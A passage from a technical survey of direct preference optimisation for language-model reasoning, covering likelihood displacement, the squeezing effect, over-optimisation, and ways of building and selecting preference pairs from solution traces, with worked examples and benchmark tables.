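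Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) studied such pairs in *Smaug*. As Razin and colleagues report, they showed in controlled settings that pairs separated by only a few edits can cause likelihood displacement. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the loss that applies only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\right]\right),$$

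where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. In the example above, $\lambda=5$ subtracts 25 from the gap of 18, and the loss rises to 1.10, well above its starting value of 0.69. With $\lambda=1$ the loss would still fall, to 0.24, so the penalty works only if it is large enough.

Another remedy is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, as *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) does for reasoning traces. Razin and colleagues prove that this term adds an upward push proportional to $\|g_w\|^2$. This push, too, can be smaller than the downward push from the rejected response.

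### Training on "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement in a much simpler setting than a long trace. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was a single token. The largest falls in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs, included these:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
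|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. The largest fall in the table was harmless because other spellings of the same answer became more likely, while part of the probability lost in Gemma's small fall went to the opposite answer. The same thing happened with IPO and in models that had not gone through SFT first.

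The network turns the prompt into a vector and scores each token by taking the dot product of that vector with the token's own. DPO moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen token "No" is $(-2,0)$, the rejected token "Never" is $(-3,1)$ and "Yes" is $(2,0)$, where the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "No" minus "Never" is $(1,-1)$, and adding this to the prompt's vector changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so its probability falls only when the change to the prompt's vector has the stronger effect.

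For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for the similarity of a pair. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The name stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. The score has the same form as the condition on gradients above, but needs only one pass over the data. To test it, they sorted general instruction-following datasets by the score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in the higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the falls on this data. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

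Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preference pairs were sampled from the model itself, and for over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead, and by more than adding an SFT term did.

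They did not run a similar test on mathematics, but they suggest that the drops in mathematics benchmark scores that earlier studies observed after DPO are cases of the same problem, because only a few responses to such questions are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. This claim is too strong for reasoning traces. Even if a problem has only one correct answer, a model can write a correct solution in an enormous number of ways, and probability can move from one correct solution to another.

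### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland give a different account in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They found that pushing down an unlikely response mostly raises the probability of the response that is already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Pushing down one token raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely token gains most. The table shows the effect of one large step, with a step size of 2.

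| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

D's probability was only 0.01, yet pushing it down cut B's probability by more than half. If B begins a correct solution, A a common mistake and D a rare one, pushing down the rare mistake has made the common one more likely. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over the alternatives.

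This suggests that the source of the rejected traces matters. An offline dataset can contain mistakes like D, which the current policy would almost never make. Samples from the policy itself are more often like A. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise links the squeezing effect to rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO also lowers the probability of some responses. However, GRPO usually samples those responses from a recent copy of the policy.

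Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing alone explains likelihood displacement. DPO raises the chosen token's score while lowering the rejected token's, and in the simplified model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the two effects cancel for every other token. If B is chosen and D rejected, B's score rises by 2, D's falls by 2, and B's probability increases to 0.65. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token never loses probability in this setting, where the network's internal vector for the prompt stays fixed.

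The cancellation is exact only when the two tokens follow the same text. Once two reasoning traces diverge, their corresponding tokens follow different text, so squeezing can still contribute. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that several effects from the simplified model also appear during fine-tuning of real language models.

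### A response that no pair contains

The DPO loss also does not constrain the probability of responses outside the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* using an example with three possible responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
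| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, however much probability the policy gives $y_3$. PPO cannot produce the same policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

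The counterexample breaks an assumption of the DPO derivation, which requires the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability. A language model with a softmax output meets that requirement, at least in principle. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The bad policy still minimises the DPO loss, but PPO could now reach nearly the same policy. With $\beta=0.1$, this would happen if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 0.61 above $y_1$, which the single preference pair doesn't rule out. The example therefore no longer separates the two methods. The pair provides no evidence about $y_3$ to either method, and PPO's result depends on how well the reward model generalises.

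The example also applies less directly to finite training, because a softmax network can't make $b$ exactly zero and so never reaches the minimum. This alone does little to stop probability moving to $y_3$, since a policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.1, $10^{-14}$ and about 0.9 has a loss of only 0.05. The starting point does more to prevent it. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the probability of $y_3$ would fall from its initial 0.01. A real network shares its parameters between responses, so training on the pair can also change the score of $y_3$.

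Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, a much smaller effect than in the counterexample. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Their experiments on code are a separate, stronger test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that does not depend on driving a probability to zero. If one label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ and another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the loss is lowest when the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model gives them equal probabilities, a policy that gives each 0.5 has the same loss as one that gives each 0.01 and an unseen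 response 0.98. Human preferences can conflict like this, but a checker's labels do not, because it gives the same solution the same verdict every time.

They also trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a tree with three branches at each point. The data contained one preference between two paths, and they first trained the network on the chosen path with SFT. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method that stops widening the gap at a set margin) all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data.

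### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training on DPO's implicit reward makes quality rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. For each size they used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the model can drift from the reference model. They saved checkpoints during and at the end of one pass through the data, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

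For all three methods, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. Runs that allowed a lot of drift often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO was the least affected method, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve $d(a-b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, to results from reinforcement learning. The same form of curve also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in win rate but do not favour Gao and colleagues' formula.

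Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated much with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer therefore has to generate and judge responses to find the best checkpoint, which takes little effort on problems with a checker.

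One cause may be that a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features. The smallest model's implicit reward tracked response length most closely. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature involved.

### Whether right-or-wrong answers need a different loss

Lin and Han (2026) argue in *Surgical Post-Training* that ranking is the wrong aim for reasoning, because a solution is either correct or incorrect, while a story only has to be better than another. They want training to make correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely, but DPO can meet its objective mainly by making incorrect solutions less likely.

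Their method starts with the policy's own wrong solutions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrects the false steps and changes as little else as possible. They discard pairs in which the correction alters too much of the text, so the two traces usually differ only where the reasoning does. The simpler of their two losses treats each trace separately:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l))\big],$$

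where $\hat r_\theta$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO and BCE stands for binary cross-entropy.

In the opening example, the implicit rewards are −0.5 for the chosen trace and −2.3 for the rejected one. This loss would also have fallen, from 1.39 to 1.07, so it does not rule out likelihood displacement. Once displacement has occurred, however, it pushes the chosen trace up with a weight of 0.62 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.09, whereas DPO gives both a weight of 0.14.

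Their second loss, BCO (binary classifier optimisation), subtracts a running average $\delta$ of all the implicit rewards from each reward before applying the formula. Lin and Han subtract $\delta$ because high rewards would otherwise make the gradient vanish too early. But the subtraction means that BCO only partly does what they argue a loss should do. If every trace in the dataset loses the same amount of implicit reward, $\delta$ falls by that amount too and the loss does not change. BCO therefore compares each trace with an average across all problems rather than with a fixed value.

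They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,000 pairs with the model's long-reasoning mode switched off. Connect4 tests whether a model can find winning moves in a board game, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions.

| Training | Six mathematics tests, average | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 10.9% | 83.0% |
| SFT on the corrected traces | 50.5% | 14.1% | 80.0% |
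| First half of the BCE loss, corrected traces only | 45.3% | 35.2% | 83.7% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 31.8% | 84.7% |
| BCE | 51.5% | 31.1% | 85.8% |
| BCO | 52.1% | 36.0% | 84.8% |

DPO gained 0.1 points in mathematics, compared with about 5 for the two alternatives, which fits the argument against ranking. But the third method involves no ranking and did worse than DPO. Lin and Han attribute this to training only on correct traces, which also raises the probability of near-identical wrong ones. Plain SFT has the same weakness, yet it gained 3.7 points. SFT ran at five times BCO's learning rate and its gradient does not fade, so the size of the updates may explain part of the difference.

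When Lin and Han added an SFT term to DPO, it scored only 0.4 to 1.4 points below BCO on three mathematics tests. The BCO scores in that comparison match those from their run on only 2,000 pairs, so BCO's lead might be larger with the full data. The data mattered about as much as the loss. Training with BCO on 2,000 solutions written directly by Gemini lowered the mathematics average to 44.1%, whereas training on 2,000 corrected pairs gave 49.0%.

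Lowering the probability of wrong traces may still be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests, based on win rates, that it helps DPO generalise better than SFT. In Lin and Han's experiment, DPO did far better than SFT on Connect4, a task outside the training data. But the method that used only corrected traces and the implicit reward did even better, which suggests that the reference model in the loss is the main cause of the improvement over SFT.

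### Why accuracy can rise as chosen traces become rarer

A fall in the probability of particular chosen traces need not reduce accuracy. The main argument starts from the usual practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If these responses then resemble samples from the reference model, their average log ratio is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

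which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this result as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. That goes too far, since Razin and colleagues found groups of pairs for which it rose.

Reasoning data often departs from the argument's premise, because a checker may have kept only the correct samples. Suppose the chosen traces are correct samples from the reference model, which solves the problem with probability $p$, and the trained policy solves it with probability $p'$. The average log ratio is then

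$$\ln\frac{p'}{p}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

If accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, the first term is only 1.1. The second term measures how much the policy has changed the way it writes correct solutions. For traces of 1,000 tokens, an average change of 0.006 per token makes this term about 6.1, so the average log ratio is −5. Accuracy has tripled while the typical chosen trace has become about 148 times less likely, as in the opening example. The same fall could also occur when accuracy drops, so the log-probability of chosen traces doesn't show whether accuracy has improved.

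Most of the direct evidence comes from summarisation. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the chosen responses' implicit reward fell, and declined only after a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily harmful under standard training, and may even be necessary for improvement.

Lin and Han's DPO run gives limited evidence for mathematics. Later in training, the implicit reward of the chosen traces stopped rising while that of the rejected traces fell sharply. Average accuracy was almost unchanged by the end, so DPO did not make the model worse, but it missed much of the benefit of the corrected traces, since SFT on the same traces improved accuracy.

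## Building preference pairs from reasoning traces

To train with DPO on mathematics problems that come with an answer key but no preferences, developers sample several traces for each problem, label them and decide which ones to pair. If a policy solves a problem in 18 of 30 attempts, developers can pair a correct trace with an incorrect one in 216 ways. They can also cut the traces short or compare single steps.

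The choice of preference pairs can decide whether DPO helps at all. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used the same DPO loss with two kinds of pairs. One kind gave no improvement over SFT, while the other gave gains that continued as the dataset grew.

### Sampling, pairing and repeating

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, adapted iterative DPO to reasoning. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, and about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Each round had four steps:

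1. Sample 30 traces per problem from the current model.
2. Label a trace correct if its final answer matches the answer key, and incorrect otherwise.
3. Form 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct trace as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.
4. Train the model on these pairs, with a frozen copy from the start of the round as the reference model. The result becomes the current model for the next round.

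In the third step, they pair correct traces with incorrect ones by going through both lists in parallel, returning to the start of a list when it runs out. For example, with 24 correct traces and 6 incorrect ones, ten pairs would use ten correct traces once each, while four of the incorrect traces would appear twice. They also add the dataset's own solution to the correct traces, so a problem that the model never solves can still produce pairs, although one that it always solves produces none.

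The loss adds an SFT term on the chosen trace to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. This likelihood term is meant to stop chosen traces from becoming less likely, but the division by length makes it weak at first. For a chosen trace of 200 tokens, the term pushes up the log-probability with a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. The DPO loss starts with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times as large. By the time the margin reaches 3, the DPO weight has also fallen to about 0.005. The likelihood term then doubles the upward push on the chosen trace, while the downward push on the rejected trace has mostly faded. In a trace of 10,000 tokens the term would be 50 times weaker.

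Pang and colleagues also tested the method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the chosen traces | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| SFT on the chosen traces, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
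| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

The differences between the rows are still informative, but the scores themselves are out of date. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model about a seventeenth of the size, gets 94.1% on GSM8K before any further preference training.

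Comparing the first round with plain DPO is the fairest test of the likelihood term, because both used the same pairs. The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, where plain DPO had not helped. The larger gap on GSM8K, between 61.8% for plain DPO and 81.6% after four rounds, also reflects the three extra rounds.

Pang and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected traces during training on GSM8K. Plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen traces. SFT on the chosen traces raised the log-probabilities of the rejected traces almost as much as those of the chosen ones. Only the loss combining DPO and SFT made the chosen traces more likely and the rejected traces less likely.

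The four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points on GSM8K. Sampling from an improved model was more useful than collecting more pairs from the original one. Doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. But every round used the same problems, and a better model makes fewer mistakes on them. A model that answers a problem correctly 99% of the time will produce no incorrect traces in 74% of batches of 30 samples. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. For the later rounds on GSM8K, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping to get enough mistakes.

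Some of the improvement came from making the model more consistent. With majority voting over 32 samples, GSM8K accuracy rose from 70.7% to 88.7%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 26 without voting.

### When the likelihood term hurts

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that the same term could make a model worse. Their policies solve problems by writing Python code, reading its output and continuing, for up to six turns. The DPO loss leaves out the code's output tokens because the policy did not write them.

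Xiong and colleagues differed from Pang and colleagues mainly in their starting model. They first fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-7B, an open model from Google, on 510,000 solutions. For comparison, they also started from a version with only 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, enough to learn to call Python.

| Starting model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT | None | 77.5% | 46.1% |
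| Full SFT | Three rounds of DPO | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Full SFT | The same, with the likelihood term | 81.7% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps of SFT | None | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| 100 steps of SFT | One round of DPO | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| 100 steps of SFT | The same, with the likelihood term | 61.0% | 30.1% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model is underfitted, meaning it has not yet learned the task well from SFT. This would explain the earlier result, because Llama-2-70B-Chat had no specific training on these problems.

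However, the two halves of the table also differ in the number of rounds. With the likelihood term, the fully trained model scored best after the second round. Without it, the second-round model scored 82.5% on GSM8K and 49.7% on MATH. If the scores in the table come from the best round, the term had lowered them by only 0.8 and 0.2 points by then, and most of the gap appeared in the third round. The harm may therefore come from using the term repeatedly, whatever the starting model. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the term concentrates the policy on fewer solutions, which makes the samples for the next round less varied.

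A result from Pang and colleagues also complicates the explanation. They tried SFT on the chosen traces before DPO, and plain DPO still reached only 60.3% on GSM8K, compared with 73.1% with the likelihood term. But that SFT stage was much smaller and its model solved only 65.2% of the problems, so the model may still have been underfitted.

The learning rate could matter too. Xiong and colleagues saw the policy's reasoning collapse after a few steps of DPO at $10^{-6}$, so they used $4\times10^{-7}$ for this model. Pang and colleagues used $7\times10^{-7}$ on a model ten times larger. The likelihood term may have partly compensated for updates that were too large, but neither group tested this.

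In the third round, the chosen traces were more likely with the likelihood term (average log-probability −126) than without it (−166). But the run with the term was less accurate, so preventing likelihood displacement does not guarantee better reasoning.

### Keeping the samples varied

By the last round, 76% of the traces that Xiong and colleagues sampled were correct, up from 47% in the first. To keep some variety, they took 20 samples per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. When they took all 30 from the current model instead, MATH accuracy was 49.5% rather than 51.2%, and it stopped improving in the third round.

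The number of samples mattered mainly because hard problems need many attempts before one succeeds. Six samples covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%. Final MATH accuracy was 49.2% with six samples and 51.2% with either 12 or 30.

The reference model also had a large effect. Replacing it with the latest model each round gave 83.9% on GSM8K, while keeping the original SFT model gave 79.9%. The formula for the best policy suggests why. A round of ideal training multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, before rescaling. If the next round starts from the result and uses it as the reference, the factors accumulate, so after three rounds

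$$\pi_3(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{3\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A single round with a third of the KL penalty would produce the same policy. Weakening the penalty within each round worked less well. With $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1, the first round improved accuracy more, but the policy lost variety and finished at 81.7%.

A matching final answer is not always a good reason to choose a trace. Xiong and colleagues found that the model sometimes ignored an error from its code and gave the right answer, apparently from memory. They removed these traces from the correct set.

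### Comparing two versions of one step

Two independently sampled traces differ in wording, order and method as well as in the mistake, and DPO treats all these differences as part of the preference. Step-DPO, which Lai, Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes most of them. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains, it keeps the correct opening steps of a solution and compares a correct next step with the first incorrect one. In the face-mask problem, both sides could begin with "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day". The chosen continuation would be "6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days" and the rejected one "6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days".

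The loss is still the DPO loss, with the shared steps $s_{<k}$ added to the prompt. It does not push down the probability of the correct multiplication before the mistake or of anything after the mistake. However, the preferred and rejected steps can be very similar, and similar responses are one cause of likelihood displacement.

Step-DPO also needs to find the first mistake, and relies on a stronger language model such as GPT-4 to do so. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses, as a baseline, a version of Step-DPO that finds the mistake with a Math-Shepherd-style process reward model instead. *CPL* (2024) argues that comparing only the first wrong step with a correction explores too few lines of reasoning.

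*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search to build preference pairs. The problem is the root of the tree, and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeatedly follows branches that look promising or have had few visits, samples several new steps and then tries one step further. A correct final answer scores 1, an incorrect one −1 and an unfinished solution 0. A step's Q-value is the average score of the attempts that pass through it. If one step has scores of 1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, its Q-value is 0.4. If an alternative from the same point has scores of 0, −1, −1 and 0, its Q-value is −0.5, and the two steps form a preference pair in which the first is preferred. The method needs only an answer key, not people or a stronger model to judge the steps.

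Chen and colleagues also add a value model, a single extra layer on the policy. The value model learns from the Q-values and the pairs. Another loss term keeps the policy's implicit reward margins close to the differences between the value model's predictions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that can run Python. OCWCourses contains university-level science problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OCWCourses |
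|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.7% | 56.9% | 27.5% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% | 28.3% |
| Step pairs, without the term linking policy and value model | 80.2% | 58.3% | 32.1% |
| Full method | 81.7% | 59.5% | 34.2% |

Removing the linking term cut the full method's advantage over ordinary DPO by about half, so the value model seems to matter about as much as the change to step pairs.

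The policy's implicit reward ranked the training pairs well but did poorly on pairs from new problems. The value model's accuracy was more stable. This is some evidence for keeping a separate scorer even when the policy learns from pairs, though the value model here shares nearly all its parameters with the policy.

### Finding the first pit

Setlur and colleagues used a related scheme, which Hwang and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024. It aims to find the "first pit", the step after which the policy can rarely recover.

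GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters on these and sampled eight incorrect traces per problem. They cut each trace after every step, let the SFT model finish it repeatedly, and estimated the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed. For a made-up trace with four steps, the estimates could be:

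| Steps kept | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97% |
| 1–2 | 40% | 92% |
| 1–3 | 2% | 10% |
| 1–4 | 2% | 10% |

The pit is step 3, the first step with the lowest estimate. The rejected response consists of steps 1 to 3, and step 4 is not used in training. The chosen response is a complete correct solution. Using five attempts makes the fatal step easier to identify, because a step that only makes the problem harder, such as step 2, barely reduces the chance of success.

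The change at each step is that step's advantage, as in PPO. Step 3's advantage is 0.10 − 0.92 = −0.82. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitable pairs of steps has the same solution as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to imitate its own steps, weighting each by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage.

The result follows from the DPO derivation. Suppose that two possible next steps follow the same partial solution, and that the preference between them follows the Bradley–Terry model with their advantages as the rewards. The best policy is then

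$$\pi^*(s\mid x,s_{<k})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(s\mid x,s_{<k})\exp\left(\frac{A(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Weighted imitation has the same solution. It samples each step $s$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(s)$ and multiplies the step's log-likelihood by $\exp(A(s)/\beta)$. The policy that maximises the total weighted log-likelihood therefore gives each step a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(s)\exp(A(s)/\beta)$.

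For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to choose a step that leads to success 90% of the time or one that does so 10% of the time. Their advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. With $\beta=0.5$, the weights are 2.23 and 0.45, and the better step's probability rises from 50% to 83%. If both steps led to success 50% of the time, their advantages would be zero and nothing would change. Training thus concentrates on the steps that affect the outcome, even though the labels come from checking only final answers.

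Most of the experiments use pairs that only approximate those in the proof. The chosen response is a whole solution that need not share any steps with the rejected one, and the method always labels it as preferred, rather than doing so with a probability that depends on the advantages. *GPO* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for its own method, which focuses on critical steps, and reports gains of 1.1 to 6.7 points over plain DPO on seven test scores.

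### What the eightfold claim measures

The eightfold efficiency gain in the title of Setlur and colleagues' paper refers to the number of synthetic problems. A model trained with their step-based DPO on a given set of problems was about as accurate as one trained with SFT on eight times as many would be. SFT on the model's own correct solutions gave a gain equivalent to doubling the number of problems.

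The error rate of SFT fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. On these curves, eight times as many problems reduce the error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. For example, an error rate of 30% on GSM8K would fall to 22%, and one of 60% on MATH would fall to 54%.

The claim also leaves out the computation needed to sample incorrect traces and complete each one many times from every step. The claim is most relevant when sampling from the policy is much easier than getting new problems or solutions from a stronger model.

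Standard DPO, which paired whole correct and incorrect solutions, improved little as the number of problems grew. Setlur and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but could not fully prevent DPO from doing worse than SFT. Pairing the correct and incorrect solutions that differed most in their text helped somewhat, but less than locating the pit. Setlur and colleagues argue that arbitrary pairs assign credit to the wrong steps, such as a harmless phrase that happens to appear more often in incorrect solutions.

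Correct traces can also contain bad steps. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, and her family gives her another $45. The model's solution states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, ignores this result and still reaches the correct answer of $5. The step has a low advantage because the model often reaches a wrong answer after similar steps. When the researchers also cut correct traces at such steps and used the truncated traces as rejected responses, errors on MATH fell further at every dataset size.

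This works only if bad steps lower the policy's chance of success. Once a policy has learned to get the right answer despite a false step, the step's estimated advantage is high and training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model on a small artificial task in which the model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Step-based DPO helped a lot when SFT had stopped early, but it did no better than further SFT when the starting model had already memorised the training examples.

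### Selecting pairs during training

Datasets of long traces can contain many pairs that are of little use for training. Wu and colleagues started with 3,000 published pairs and kept 1,659 after removing repeated problems and pairs with the same final answer on both sides. They then added pairs with mistakes from a small reasoning model, for a total of 4,134. The traces can be long, and the training limit was about 33,000 tokens per sequence.

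Their method, SAGE, selects pairs according to the policy's current mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the correct label. The size of the loss gradient is $1-p$, and the curvature, which measures how quickly that gradient changes, is $p(1-p)$. Wu and colleagues score a pair by the ratio

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the score is 9 when $p=0.1$, 1 when $p=0.5$ and 0.11 when $p=0.9$. In practice, SAGE computes the score separately for the chosen and rejected responses, adds the two and divides by the total length. Only the highest-scoring pairs then contribute to training. The scoring needs no gradients, so it costs much less than training on every pair.

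A fixed selection of pairs would soon become outdated. Wu and colleagues ranked all the pairs at steps 50, 150 and 250 of a training run, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. SAGE therefore divides the data into pools, with more hard pairs as training proceeds, and scores each pool with the latest policy.

The SAGE paper describes the best pairs as "stable confident errors", which combine a strong correction with low curvature. But both quantities depend only on $p$, and the ratio of correction to curvature always rises as $p$ falls, so ranking single responses of equal length by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by gradient size. Dividing by the curvature matters only because it gives very confident mistakes more weight when SAGE adds the two scores and adjusts for length. At the start of training, if the policy is a copy of the reference model,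 every $p$ is 0.5 and the score favours short traces.

Some direct evidence supports the role of curvature. Wu and colleagues measured curvature in the network's parameters and found that the high-curvature pairs SAGE avoids caused gradient spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for the pairs SAGE keeps. Removing curvature from the score also lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on four tests.

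The experiments used noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. NCA is a loss that evaluates each response separately. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | NCA on all pairs | NCA on a random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 56.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% |
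| Qwen3-4B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 71.8% |

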